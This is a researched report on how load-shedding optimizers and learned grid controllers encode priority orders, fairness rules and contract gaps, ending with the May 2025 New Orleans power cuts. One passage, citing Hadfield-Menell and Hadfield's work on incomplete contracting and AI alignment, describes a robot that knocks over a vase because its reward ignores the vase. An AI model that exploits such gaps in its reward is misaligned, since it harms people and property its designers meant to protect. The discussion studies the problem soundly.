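The Phoenix trial did not slow anyone's real work. In commercial use, the cloud company's customer would accept a tier, and Colangelo and colleagues suggest offering lower prices or more computing in return. But a hospital or school that uses an AI service may be a customer of that customer. It would have no part in choosing the tier and might not know that one exists.

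Users can label their own jobs, but Emerald's AI agents can also predict the labels, according to NVIDIA (2025), so even the direct customer may not make the choice. A job that looks like routine batch work could have a deadline that the agents have no information about. Showing customers the predicted labels and letting them correct mistakes before a shortage would reduce that risk.

Moving work to another city affects different people. Williams and colleagues limited the power of an Oracle cluster in Ashburn, Virginia, for three hours and let some of its inference move to Chicago. The requests came from a benchmarking program that imitated users. Responses to requests that stayed in Ashburn began about 30 milliseconds later on average, and the Chicago cluster drew 3.1 kilowatts more. Both cities are in PJM's region, so the shifted work would still add to demand during a region-wide shortage,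 though the move could relieve an overloaded line in Virginia.

The Phoenix team had no access to the backup generators, so its cuts came entirely from slower computing and added no exhaust for the neighbors. Other projects may rely partly on generation. In September 2026 Emerald, Google and NVIDIA launched an alliance for flexible data centers, and Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists "paired generation" among the ways a site can reduce what it draws from the grid. EPRI's framework does not prescribe a technology, so a data center could in principle meet the same class by pausing jobs or running diesel generators. EPRI's program plans to examine renewable fuels as a replacement for diesel, according to EPRI Journal (2025). Neighbors would need to know which method a site uses, because a record of megawatts cut does not show whether its generators ran.

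## How an existing order enters an optimizer

The software in Phoenix worked within tiers that people had assigned to each job. A dispatch optimizer that cuts power across a whole grid also needs people to give it a priority order, as numbers and limits. Surveys of outage costs can supply the weights, critical-load lists can put some feeders off limits, and contracts can set the sequence of cuts. A learned controller can also pick up an order from records of what operators did in earlier shortages. Whoever turns these documents into numbers has to settle questions the documents leave open, and a small change in a number can move an outage from one neighborhood to another.

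### The problem the program solves

Engineers give each feeder a weight, w, which is the cost of cutting one megawatt there for an hour. The program chooses the size of the cut, s, at each feeder. For n feeders it must:

minimize w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

subject to three conditions:

- The cuts add up to the total shortfall.
- No feeder loses more than the limit set for it.
- The power on every line stays within what that line can carry.

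If no line is overloaded, the program cuts the load with the lowest weight first and works upward until it has covered the shortfall. Line limits complicate this, because a cut in the wrong place doesn't relieve an overloaded line.

*Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version that also counts the cost of running power plants. It uses one weight for all customers, set so high that avoiding load cuts takes priority over saving fuel.

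An optimizer can still cut power unevenly when it gives every customer the same weight. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) set the cost of cuts at $500,000 per megawatt-hour everywhere on a simulated network with 14 buses, the points where lines meet. The simulation then removed the largest generator, which left 440 MW of capacity for 518 MW of demand. Without a rule to spread the cuts, the program made them all at three buses and disconnected almost everyone at one of them. Line limits and losses made those buses the cheapest places to cut, so the layout of the network produced a priority order even though nobody had ranked the customers.

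### One hour with a 30 MW shortfall

Suppose a utility has four feeders and is short of 30 MW for one hour.

| Feeder | Customers | Weight per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 MW of homes | $3,000 |
| B | 18 MW of homes and a 2 MW hospital | Exempt |
| C | 20 MW of shops | $20,000 |
| D | A 40 MW data center | $500 for 15 MW of non-firm service, $30,000 for the other 25 MW |

If no line is overloaded and the utility can cut part of a feeder, the program cuts 15 MW from the data center at a cost of $7,500 and 15 MW from the homes on A at a cost of $45,000, a total of $52,500. The next table shows how the result changes with the hospital's exemption and the data center's contract.

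| Case | Homes on A and B | Shops on C | Data center D | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 MW, all on A | 0 | 15 MW | $52,500 |
| Only the hospital is exempt on B | 15 MW, in any split | 0 | 15 MW | $52,500 |
| D is wholly firm | 20 MW, all on A | 10 MW | 0 | $260,000 |
| Only the hospital is exempt, and D is wholly firm | 30 MW, in almost any split | 0 | 0 | $90,000 |

The non-firm clause in the data center's contract saves $207,500 in this hour, nearly all of it for the shops. The exemption for the homes on B adds no cost while the data center absorbs half of the shortfall, but it adds $170,000 once the data center is firm.

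When only the hospital is exempt, the homes on feeders A and B have the same weight, so which homes lose power may depend on which feeder comes first in the data file or on the program's search method. Without a rule for ties, such as taking turns, the same homes could lose power every time.

Equipment can also break the tie. Suppose the data center can adjust its use to the megawatt, but the homes on each feeder must be switched on or off together. If all of B is exempt, the cheapest plan switches off the 20 MW on A and takes only 10 MW from the data center, which keeps 5 MW of its non-firm supply while A is dark. If only the hospital is exempt, the cheapest plan switches off the 18 MW of homes on B and takes 12 MW from the data center. The homes on B would then lose power in every shortage of this size, only because their block is 2 MW smaller than A's.

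### Weights from outage-cost surveys

An optimizer that ranks feeders needs separate values of lost load for different kinds of customers, because a single value cannot rank them. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) explains that the Texas commission adopted $35,000 per megawatt-hour for planning, a figure that covers all customers. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* also gives a single headline value, £23,271, although NERA warns that it masks other findings.

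Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), the source of the Texas figures, has such values, but Brattle asked households and businesses different questions. It asked households whether they would pay a hypothetical company a certain fee for backup power during a single outage. It asked businesses to estimate what the outage would cost them. Income limits a household's answer, while a business can report a loss larger than it could pay to avoid. An optimizer that compares the homes on A with the shops on C would therefore be comparing willingness to pay with estimated losses.

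The order of cuts also depends on where the boundaries between classes fall. Brattle's value for small businesses, defined as those using less than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, was $666,907 per megawatt-hour. If the shops on C fell into that class and the data center were wholly firm, the program would take the last 10 MW from the data center at $30,000 instead of from the shops. A utility could reverse the order of the two by reclassifying the shops, even though an outage would do the same harm as before.

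The averages also depend on which customers utilities are expected to cut. Texas utilities have rarely disconnected customers on the transmission network, even in long shortages. When Brattle left those customers out, the average for a one-hour outage rose from $35,685 to $61,394. Senate Bill 6 has since made many new transmission customers available for cuts, which weakens the case for leaving this group out.

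Estimates of outage costs change as researchers collect more data. Berkeley Lab's *ICE Calculator 2* (2026) describes a US tool for making these estimates. The version released in February 2026 includes seven factors missing from the version released ten months earlier. If a utility took its weights directly from such a tool, a software update could change who loses power without a regulator considering the change.

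### How income affects the weights

Some estimates value a household's lost time at its members' wages. *Equity in Energy Resilience* (Murphy and Kwoka, 2024) compares two workers in the San Francisco Bay Area this way. An eight-hour outage costs $60 for a worker with the median income of the lowest-paid tenth and $2,138 for one with the median income of the highest-paid tenth. If the two used the same amount of electricity, an optimizer that used these costs as weights would cut off the low earner first.

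Murphy and Kwoka also compare the losses with each household's weekly income. With a week's spoiled groceries added, the outage costs the poorer household $153, or 53% of its income, and the richer one $2,408, or 23%. An optimizer that used these percentages as weights would cut off the richer household first. Another correction they describe, from 1971, adjusts what people are willing to pay by the ratio of their income to the average. Dividing by that ratio would double the weight of a household with half the average income.

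A utility can avoid ranking homes by income if it gives them all the same weight, as in the example. The bias would then affect only the comparison between homes and businesses. More detailed data could worsen the bias. If the homes on A were poorer than those on B and the utility estimated a value for each feeder, A's weight might be $2,500 and B's $3,500. The two feeders would no longer be tied, and A would always lose power first.

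Willingness to pay can also fail to reflect medical need. Brattle found that households with someone whose health depends on electricity would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but the difference disappeared as outages got longer. For someone on an oxygen machine, the danger grows once the backup battery is empty. A rule that keeps the power on would protect that person better than a weight based on what the household says it would pay.

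### Exclusions and strict sequences

Engineers apply a critical-load list by setting a feeder's maximum loss of load to zero. Zhou and colleagues note that the limit can also be a percentage, which protects the critical part of the load. If the utility has a switch that separates the hospital from the homes on feeder B, it can set B's limit at 90% instead of zero. The optimizer cannot exceed either limit, however much it would save elsewhere.

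But if the exclusions cover too much load, the problem has no solution. With B excluded, the utility in the example can cut at most 80 MW, so if the shortfall reached 85 MW, the program would find no plan that meets the conditions. Engineers can avoid this by replacing the hospital's exclusion with a weight of, say, $10 million, so that the program cuts it only after everything else, but someone then has to choose that dollar value.

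An optimizer can treat contract tiers as a strict sequence. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) gives every load a "criticality value" between 0 and 1 and requires the program to cut loads with lower values first. In the example, the $500 weight has the same effect, because the program cuts all of the data center's non-firm supply before it cuts any power to the homes.

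The two methods can give different results when a line is overloaded. Suppose the line needs 1 MW of relief. Cutting 1 MW on A provides all of it, but cutting 1 MW at the data center provides only 0.1 MW. Relieving the line by 1 MW then costs $3,000 on A and $5,000 at the data center, so an optimizer with weights cuts the homes. A strict sequence cuts 10 MW at the data center and no homes.

If the contract promises that non-firm load will be cut before any firm customer, only the strict sequence keeps that promise in all conditions. But it can also cut more load than necessary. If the line needed 5 MW of relief, the strict sequence would cut all 15 MW of non-firm load to get 1.5 MW of relief, then cut 3.5 MW from A. With weights, the optimizer would cut 5 MW from A and nothing from the data center. The people who write the contract should specify which result they want, so that the decision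 isn't left to the engineer who chooses the method.

### Learning from what operators did

Imitation learning trains a program on examples of an expert's decisions so that it makes similar ones. Researchers have used it mostly for a related task, rearranging the connections between lines to relieve overloads. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys 22 programs for that task, eight of which use imitation learning.

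The survey describes two ways to learn from an expert. Behavioral cloning copies the expert's action in each situation, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's goal. Small departures from the expert's choices can lead a cloned controller into situations that the examples never covered, where its behavior is undefined.

A controller trained on records of load shedding would learn a priority order that nobody had written down. The records would show which feeders operators cut, but often not why. Downtown Austin mostly kept its power in February 2021, partly because staff could not easily switch off the network there. A controller trained on Austin's records could learn to spare downtown, and continue to do so even if the city later installed better switches. Records from the rest of Texas would include power cuts to gas sites that fed power plants, a mistake no utility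 would want to repeat.

Inverse reinforcement learning might help by estimating the operators' priorities in a form people could inspect. But several sets of priorities can explain the same actions, so the estimate could be wrong even if it fits every record.

### Rewards in place of weights

Other learned controllers use reinforcement learning. A program tries many actions in a simulator, receives a score called a reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that score well. In an early example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) trained a controller on a simulated network with 39 buses to cut load when a short circuit made the voltage drop.

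The reward fell when voltages were too low, when the controller cut more load, and when it tried to cut load that was already gone. It dropped by 1,000 points if any voltage was still below 95% of normal four seconds after the fault cleared. The penalty for cutting load depended on the megawatts cut, regardless of which customers lost power. The researchers had made the main choice about which customers could lose power before training began, when they allowed the controller to cut load at only three buses.

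More recent papers differ in how much of an order their rewards contain. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of simulated test problems, penalizes unserved demand equally at every bus. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) lists six rewards from earlier research on rearranging lines. They depend on factors such as line loading, energy losses and whether the grid is still running, and none of them distinguishes between customers.

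The controller in Abdeen, Gill and Jin's *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) decides which critical loads to reconnect after a disaster has cut a local network off from the main grid. The loads are ranked by priority numbers. The reward is the power restored to each load multiplied by its number, minus penalties for dropping a load again and for letting voltages leave their normal range. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) also weights the power restored to each load, then subtracts penalties for energy losses and violated limits.

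Even when the reward includes a ranking, a controller can reconnect loads in a different order. Suppose a 2 MW hospital has a priority of 5 and 2 MW of homes have a priority of 1. Reconnecting the hospital earns 10 points, but if doing so disturbs the voltage enough to incur a 12-point penalty, a well-trained controller reconnects the homes first. Abdeen and colleagues explain that they used a penalty because reinforcement learning cannot impose the voltage limits directly. An ordinary optimizer with the same penalties could make the same choice, but engineers could list the terms in its objective and see which one outweighed the hospital. A trained neural network stores its rule in thousands of numbers or more, and no single number represents the hospital.

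The controllers can also learn behavior that the reward does not specify. When wind and solar forecasts were unreliable, the controller that Abdeen and colleagues trained reconnected loads more gradually and relied more on fuel-burning generators, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The behavior was sensible in this case, but a reader of the priority numbers could not have predicted that some customers would wait longer on a day with a poor forecast.

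Machine learning can leave the order visible. Zhou and colleagues kept the weights and limits in an ordinary optimizer and trained a neural network only to predict which limits would matter in each situation. The computer then solves a much smaller problem within milliseconds. The network could wrongly predict that a hospital's limit does not matter, and the smaller problem would leave it out. The utility can catch this error by checking the answer against the full list of limits before it opens any breakers.

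### What control rooms use now

Relay settings determined the cuts in Britain in 2019, and Austin Energy used a preloaded list in 2021 until staff took over. Vu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that utilities also handled low voltage mostly with rule-based relays. Grid operators use optimizers to schedule power plants, but they generally let the utilities choose which feeders to cut.

Programs that choose for themselves which customers lose power are mainly at the research stage. Fang, Vu, Zhou, Abdeen and their colleagues all tested theirs on simulated networks, the largest with 123 buses. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) proposes using its imitation-learning program, which rearranges lines, only to make recommendations to human operators. Emerald's software has reduced real power use, but it chooses among computing jobs, not feeders. Utilities do not always announce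 changes to their control-room software, so practice could be ahead of the published research.

### When the contract does not cover the situation

In the example, the data center's contract makes 15 of its 40 MW non-firm. Suppose it is using only 30 MW when the shortage begins, and the utility is still 30 MW short. The contract could mean that the data center must cut its use *by* 15 MW, or that it must cut its use *to* its firm 25 MW.

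| Reading of the contract | Data center D | Homes on A | Shops on C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce by 15 MW | 15 MW | 15 MW | 0 | $52,500 |
| Reduce to 25 MW | 5 MW | 20 MW | 5 MW | $162,500 |

Two people on the telephone could argue about which reading is right, but a programmer has to choose one when writing the limit for D, possibly years before the shortage and without noticing the choice.

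*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that such gaps are normal. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or have someone else fill it. SPP's right to cut data centers in "other unforeseen conditions" could be one of these deliberate gaps.

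They argue that the rewards that guide AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons, and that errors in them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input and output.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people handle gaps in their instructions better than programs do, because law and custom supply the unwritten terms. They compare a robot and a worker who are each rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because breaking it does not reduce its reward. The worker walks around it, knowing that anyone who broke it would be blamed or have to pay for it. They want AI systems to be able to consult such outside norms too.

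ERCOT's program for emergency power cuts included Texas gas sites, but its terms evidently did not allow for the possibility that cutting their power would deprive power plants of fuel. An operator who knew what a site supplied would have had good reason to spare it, but the human operators in 2021 mostly lacked that information. Common sense could not make up for the missing facts, and software with a good map of the gas network might have done better than a person without one.

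Engineers could have the program stop and ask an operator whenever the written terms don't cover a case. That would work in a shortage that builds over an hour, but not in one as sudden as Britain's in 2019. For sudden shortages, people have to look for gaps in the terms beforehand, for instance by running the program on unusual cases such as a data center at partial load.

Someone also needs the authority to settle what the contract leaves open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from economics that the parties do best together if that authority goes to the one whose unwritten decisions affect their joint profit more. This is a good argument for letting the data center choose which machines to slow down, since it knows its own work. But it is a poor guide to whether the data center must reduce *by* 15 MW or *to* 25 MW. The second reading leaves the data center with 10 MW more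 and takes another 10 MW from the homes and shops, which are not parties to the contract. A regulator is better placed to settle that question because it can take their losses into account.

### Who sets the result

One way to find out who decided an outcome is to change a single input, run the program again and see whose power goes off. In the example, making the data center wholly firm moves 15 MW of cuts onto homes and shops, so the people who wrote its contract decided where those cuts fall. The regulator or utility that defined the hospital's exemption decided whether the homes on B share the cuts. Whoever chose the survey and the customer classes put the shops ahead of the homes.

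The program adds very little to the existing order beyond arithmetic, except where the rules leave a tie or a gap. In those cases, the outcome can depend on the search method or on how one programmer read a clause. The utility is still responsible for those outcomes, because it chose the software and could have written a rule for ties. An operator on duty can change the result only if there is time to review the plan and the control room allows staff to override it.

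This test is harder to apply to a learned controller. Engineers can change the situation a trained controller faces and watch its response, but they have to retrain it to see the effect of a different reward. Training usually involves chance, so the same reward can also produce different controllers. Engineers would have to repeat the training several times to tell whether a neighborhood lost power because of a number they had chosen or because of chance. With a learned controller, more of the decision therefore rests with the people who design the reward and select the training cases, even if none of them meant to rank customers.

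## What happens when fairness is added to the optimization

In the four-feeder example, the cheapest plan cuts three-quarters of the load on feeder A, which serves homes, and nothing on feeder C, which serves shops. Four proposals from 2022 to 2024 showed how an optimizer could spread such cuts more evenly. Work from 2025 and 2026 extended the idea to repair schedules and household rotations. Some fairness rules increased the load cut by about 1% in simulations, while others multiplied it. The researchers also disagree about what should be equal.

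### Capping each feeder's loss at half

If the utility adds a rule that no feeder may lose more than half its load, Feeder A can lose at most 10 MW. The data center still loses its 15 MW of non-firm supply, so the last 5 MW of the cut must come from the shops. The table compares this cap with two stricter rules. Feeder B remains exempt under all three.

| Rule | Data center D | Homes on A | Shops on C | Cost |
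|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 15 MW | 15 MW | 0 | $52,500 |
| No feeder loses more than half its load | 15 MW | 10 MW | 5 MW | $137,500 |
| Each feeder loses the same share | 15 MW | 7.5 MW | 7.5 MW | $180,000 |
| Each feeder loses the same number of megawatts | 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW | $235,000 |

Every plan cuts 30 MW, so the extra cost comes entirely from the weights, which value power for the shops at nearly seven times power for the homes. If the surveys behind those weights understate the harm to households, they also overstate the extra cost of fairness.

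The cap also halves the largest shortfall the program can cover, from 80 MW to 40 MW.

### Limiting inequality between locations

Fang and colleagues adapted the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. For each bus they calculate r, the share of its load that the program cuts. For n buses with an average share of r̄, the coefficient is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)r̄)

This measure is 0 if every bus loses the same share and 1 if a single bus takes the whole cut. In the example, with feeder B excluded, it is 0.67 for the cheapest plan and 0.22 with the half-load cap.

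The researchers added a constraint limiting G. On their 14-bus network, which had lost its largest generator, G was about 0.8 without the limit. A limit of 0.05 spread the cuts across the network, raised the total cost by 1.27%, and increased the cuts by 1.03 MW from about 81 MW.

Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, measure inequality in megawatts instead of percentages. If d is the cut at each of n loads, their rule, called ε-fairness, requires that:

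(1 − ε + ε√n) · √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) ≤ d₁ + … + dₙ

When one customer bears the whole cut, the square root of the summed squares equals the total. When all n customers share it equally, the total is √n times that square root. Setting ε to 0 therefore imposes no limit, and setting it to 1 requires equal cuts. With ten loads, setting ε to 0.5 requires cuts at least as even as an equal split among about four of them. The rule is a single second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers handle well.

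The researchers tested it on a 14-bus network with ten loads, in 9,765 scenarios, each with five damaged lines. In the worst case, the load cut rose by 24% at an ε of 0.1, by 142% at 0.5 and by 402% at 0.9. Every scenario had a solution at ε values up to 0.5, but at least 1,715 had none at 0.9. Only 634 scenarios allowed exactly equal cuts.

The kind of emergency probably explains much of the gap between these results and the 1.27%. Fang's grid was short of generation but its lines still worked, so a cut at almost any bus helped. When lines are down, cutting power to a well-supplied customer may not get any to someone on the far side of the damage. In that case, the program can make the cuts more equal only by adding cuts that help nobody.

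Sundar and colleagues also tried doubling the weights of two loads. This shifted cuts to other customers but lowered the average Gini coefficient only from 0.86 to 0.85. Combining the weights with ε-fairness worked better. At an ε of 0.6, the weights reduced the two loads' share of all cuts from 17.9% to 2.5%, while the constraint kept the cuts more even overall.

### Remembering earlier cuts

A rule applied one day at a time can still leave the same neighborhood without power every day. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, addressed this problem for wildfire shutoffs, in which utilities switch off power lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting fires. Switching off different combinations of lines can reduce the fire risk by about the same amount but leave different communities without power.

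The program makes a new plan each day and keeps a running total of the load each bus has lost. Each past cut loses a tenth of its weight in that total per day, so after a week it counts for about half. The program first finds a plan that ignores fairness, then looks for a fairer one with at most 5% more fire risk.

The researchers simulated ten days of June 2021 on a 73-bus network set in southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada, using real fire forecasts and demand patterns. Without a fairness term, 13.7% of customers' demand went unserved. Adding a heavier penalty for cutting power to buses that had already lost a lot raised the figure to 14.7%. The share of fire risk removed barely changed, from 92.8% to 92.5%.

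Another version minimized the difference between the most and least affected buses, and the load cut jumped to 43.7%. Kody and colleagues think the program narrowed the difference by cutting power to buses that could have kept it. Such cuts don't help meet a limit on the largest loss, because they don't reduce the loss at the worst-hit bus.

### Demographic limits and faster computation

Zhou and colleagues combined several limits on the same 73-bus network. No bus could lose more than 40% of its load. Other limits capped the difference in load loss between any two buses and how far any bus's loss could exceed the average.

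Zhou and colleagues also gave each bus scores for disability, language, minority status, transportation and housing type. For each feature, the program multiplies the share cut at every bus by that bus's score, adds up the results and keeps the sum below a limit. They intended this to make the cuts independent of the features. But neither the shares nor the scores can be negative, so the limit pushes cuts toward areas with low scores. It works more like a priority for high-scoring areas than like equal treatment.

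Solving the full problem took about 6 seconds, which would be fast enough in a shortage that builds over an hour. Once the neural network had predicted which limits would matter, solving the remaining equations took 0.0003 seconds. The predictions were 99.46% accurate, but the 2,500 training cases varied demand at only two buses and produced just seven patterns. The paper shows that the method is fast, but it does not compare how much load is cut with and without the fairness rules.

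### Whether fairness makes outages larger

An operator could object that a fairness rule puts the grid at greater risk or leaves more people without power. The second objection is partly right mathematically, because a new constraint can only remove plans from consideration, so it can never reduce the minimum load cut. But it may leave the minimum unchanged, as when two groups of homes have the same weight.

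More recently, *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 24 hours of repairs on a 33-bus network with six broken lines. The cheapest plan left one small area dark for 17 hours. A plan that maximized service to the worst-served bus shortened that outage to 10 hours but raised the total cost, which includes a charge for unserved demand, by 52%.

| Study | Fairness rule | Test | Effect |
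|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Constraint on the Gini coefficient of percentage cuts | 14 buses, one generator out | Cost up 1.27% |
| Sundar and colleagues | Constraint on the inequality of megawatt cuts | 14 buses, five lines damaged | Load cut up 24% to 402% in the worst cases |
| Kody and colleagues | Charge for repeated cuts, in the objective | 73 buses, ten days of fire danger | Load cut up from 13.7% to 14.7% of demand |
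| Zhou and colleagues | Constraints on percentage cuts and demographic scores | 73 buses, varying demand | Speed only |
| Mao and colleagues | Service to poorly served or vulnerable buses, in the objective | 33 buses, six lines damaged | Cost up 52% to 88%, or 8.6% with a cost limit |

The objection is therefore strong when lines are damaged or the measure rewards needless cuts, but much weaker in an ordinary generation shortage. A high percentage can also represent few megawatts if the unavoidable cut was small. In Mao's simulation, costs rose by 52% to 88%, but customers received only about 6% to 10% less energy in total.

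Putting more emphasis on fairness can lower costs. Mao and colleagues found that focusing entirely on the worst-served bus cost less than some intermediate settings, because their measure gives each bus equal importance regardless of how much power it uses. When they gave every bus the same demand, costs no longer fell as the emphasis on fairness increased.

Operators can also limit how much extra they pay for fairness. With a cap on total cost, Mao's program found a plan that cost 8.6% more than the cheapest one. The paper reports that the worst-served bus received an average of 10/24 of its demand, up from 7/24. Raising that average to 14/24 required the 52% cost increase.

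Better scheduling can sometimes give every household more time with power from the same supply. *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi, 2026) gives the example of three households that need 2, 1 and 1 kilowatts and share a supply of 3. Dividing them into two fixed groups that take turns gives each household power half the time. But any two of them can be on together, so rotating through the three possible pairs gives everyone power two-thirds of the time. On demand data from 367 Nigerian households, the paper's method gave the worst-off household more connection time than earlier methods did.

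A simulation in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) reduced power cuts to customers with medical or accessibility needs from 49.7 to 14.2 megawatt-hours, while total cuts stayed at 76.5 megawatt-hours. But the researchers fixed the total in advance, so the result doesn't show whether adding fairness would have increased it.

The risk to the grid is greatest if the program finds no solution while the frequency is falling. Sundar and colleagues suggest searching for the strictest fairness level that still has a solution. A utility could run this search in advance for likely emergencies and keep an ordinary priority list as a fallback.

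None of these tests controlled an operating feeder. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), a review, found that most fairness research on local networks deals with other problems, such as congestion, voltage and how much new generation a network can accept.

### What should be equal

Cutting power equally across buses can still treat people unequally. In Fang's network, one bus has a demand of 188.4 MW and another 7 MW. If all of that demand were residential, the two buses would serve about 47,000 and 1,750 homes at ERCOT's ratio of homes to megawatts. The Gini coefficient counts each bus once, so a home at the small bus has about 27 times as much influence on the result as a home at the large one.

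To cut supply at a bus by 15%, the utility switches off some feeders and leaves others on, rather than reducing every home's supply by 15%. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) therefore plans by household. Its rule gives the worst-off household as much connection time as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Finding the best schedule is computationally hard, but the paper shows that a program can get close to it efficiently if the network branches like a tree.

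Giving households equal time with power does not give them equal energy. Baghel and colleagues describe three households that need 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts and share a 5-kilowatt supply. If each has power two-thirds of the time, they average 0.67, 1.33 and 2 kilowatts. A schedule that makes energy more equal keeps the smallest user on all the time and gives the others an average of 1.2 kilowatts each. The largest user then has power only 40% of the time. That could be fair if the household runs an air conditioner for comfort, but not if it runs medical equipment.

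Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, show that existing schemes for sharing limits on rooftop solar output apply the same basic rule to different reference points. The four-feeder example involves a similar choice. After the data center has lost its non-firm supply, the utility still needs 15 MW. If the reference is each feeder's whole demand, the data center has already lost its 37.5%, so A and C lose 7.5 MW each and the total cost is $180,000. If the reference is firm supply alone, the data center loses another 5.8 MW, A and C lose only 4.6 MW each, and the total cost is about $287,000.

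Equal energy cuts can also harm some people more than others. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) reports that 74% of people who use medical equipment at home feared serious health complications in an outage, although 70% were prepared for one. Mao and colleagues tried to account for such differences with vulnerability scores. On the same repair schedule, a bus with the highest score kept full service while two with the lowest took more of the cuts. Several plans protected vulnerable buses without lowering the minimum level of service, but the scores were random numbers, so the test does not show which real communities would benefit.

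Scores based on real data can miss the people they should protect. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2024) combined demographic data with a synthetic Texas grid to decide which lines to bury. Directing 40% of the benefit to areas that a federal index marked as disadvantaged did not reduce outages for Indigenous communities, probably because the index gives each area a single label based on many characteristics. The researchers then directly minimized the percentage loss for the worst-affected population group, which showed how much protection was possible.

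The same kind of index can also make shutoffs in vulnerable areas more likely, rather than less. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (Greenough, Murakami and colleagues, 2025) uses social vulnerability to weight the damage from a fire, not from a loss of power, so a line through a vulnerable area counts as more dangerous. Switching it off protects residents from fire but may leave them, or people farther along the line, without electricity.

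Any of these rules also requires data on who has lost power. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, areas of Tallahassee, Florida, that sent fewer repair requests were more likely to have long outages, according to *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025). A program that tracks past cuts should therefore use records from meters or switches, not customers' reports.

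### Contract tiers and exemptions

Fairness rules can conflict with the existing order. If all four feeders had to lose the same share, the program would cut 6 MW from the exempt feeder B and leave the data center 3 MW of its non-firm supply while homes had no power. If B stays exempt but counts in the Gini coefficient, the coefficient cannot fall below 0.33. The program would then have no solution under a limit of 0.05, the strictest that Fang and colleagues tested.

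A fairness rule can hurt the households it is meant to protect. Suppose the data center were wholly non-firm. Without a cap, it would absorb the entire 30 MW shortfall and no home would lose power. With the half-load cap, the program would take only 20 MW from the data center and the other 10 MW from the homes on A.

A utility can lawfully apply a fairness term only as far as its tariffs and contracts leave it a choice, because changing its software does not change those documents. Texas utilities choose which circuits to cut, so they could probably apply a fairness rule among ordinary feeders on their own authority. A California utility would need the state commission's approval before its software could cut an exempt hospital.

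If a tariff requires non-firm load to be cut first, a cap that spares the data center violates the tariff. The data center would have no reason to complain, so enforcement would probably fall to the regulator. A rule that singled out the data center's firm supply could bring a claim of undue discrimination, as PJM's proposal did. In the United States, using minority status directly in the calculation could also face a legal challenge.

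The legally safest approach is to leave exempt feeders alone, cut non-firm load as the contracts require, and apply the fairness rule only among customers of equal rank. But if the ranking is detailed, the fairness rule may rarely apply. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* allows each load to have its own criticality value, and if no two loads have the same value, no customers are of equal rank.

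## What affected communities should be told and asked

People who may lose power can question the order of cuts only if they know what it is. On Sunday 25 May 2025, Entergy cut off about 100,000 customers in and around New Orleans without warning. Its staff stopped using the company's ranking of critical feeders six minutes after the first cut.

### The New Orleans cuts

The wider region had enough power but could not move it all to the city. A tornado in March had knocked out one of the four major lines into the area, and a dozen power plants were down for maintenance or repairs. At 4 p.m., according to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a study found that losing a second large line would overload a third and could set off cascading blackouts. Reliability standards allow 30 minutes to correct this condition. MISO looked for alternatives for 21 minutes, then ordered Entergy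 to cut 500 MW. Nine minutes later it ordered Cleco, a neighboring utility, to cut 100 MW.

Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) puts its actual cuts at 209 MW in New Orleans and 249 MW in the surrounding parishes (Louisiana's counties). The last customers got their power back at 10:41 p.m. State Representative Bayham's *House Resolution No. 257* (2025) lists about 52,000 affected Entergy customers in the city and 48,500 in three neighboring parishes. Cleco cut off some 25,000 more, according to Audacy (2025). New Orleans had more than half of Entergy's affected customers but only 46% of the megawatts Entergy cut, so whether the city bore more than its share depends on whether customers or megawatts are counted.

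Customers got no notice, and Entergy got very little. Phillip May, head of Entergy's Louisiana company, told the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025) at a hearing in June that Entergy had less than 10 minutes to comply with MISO's order. But MISO and the utilities had been discussing possible load cuts since Saturday. J.T. Smith of MISO told the commissioners that MISO should have warned the public much earlier and considered calling on interruptible customers. About 160 MW of interruptible load was available, but all of it required more than four hours' notice, so the call would have had to go out by about noon. Only customers on the side of the bottleneck that was short of power could have helped.

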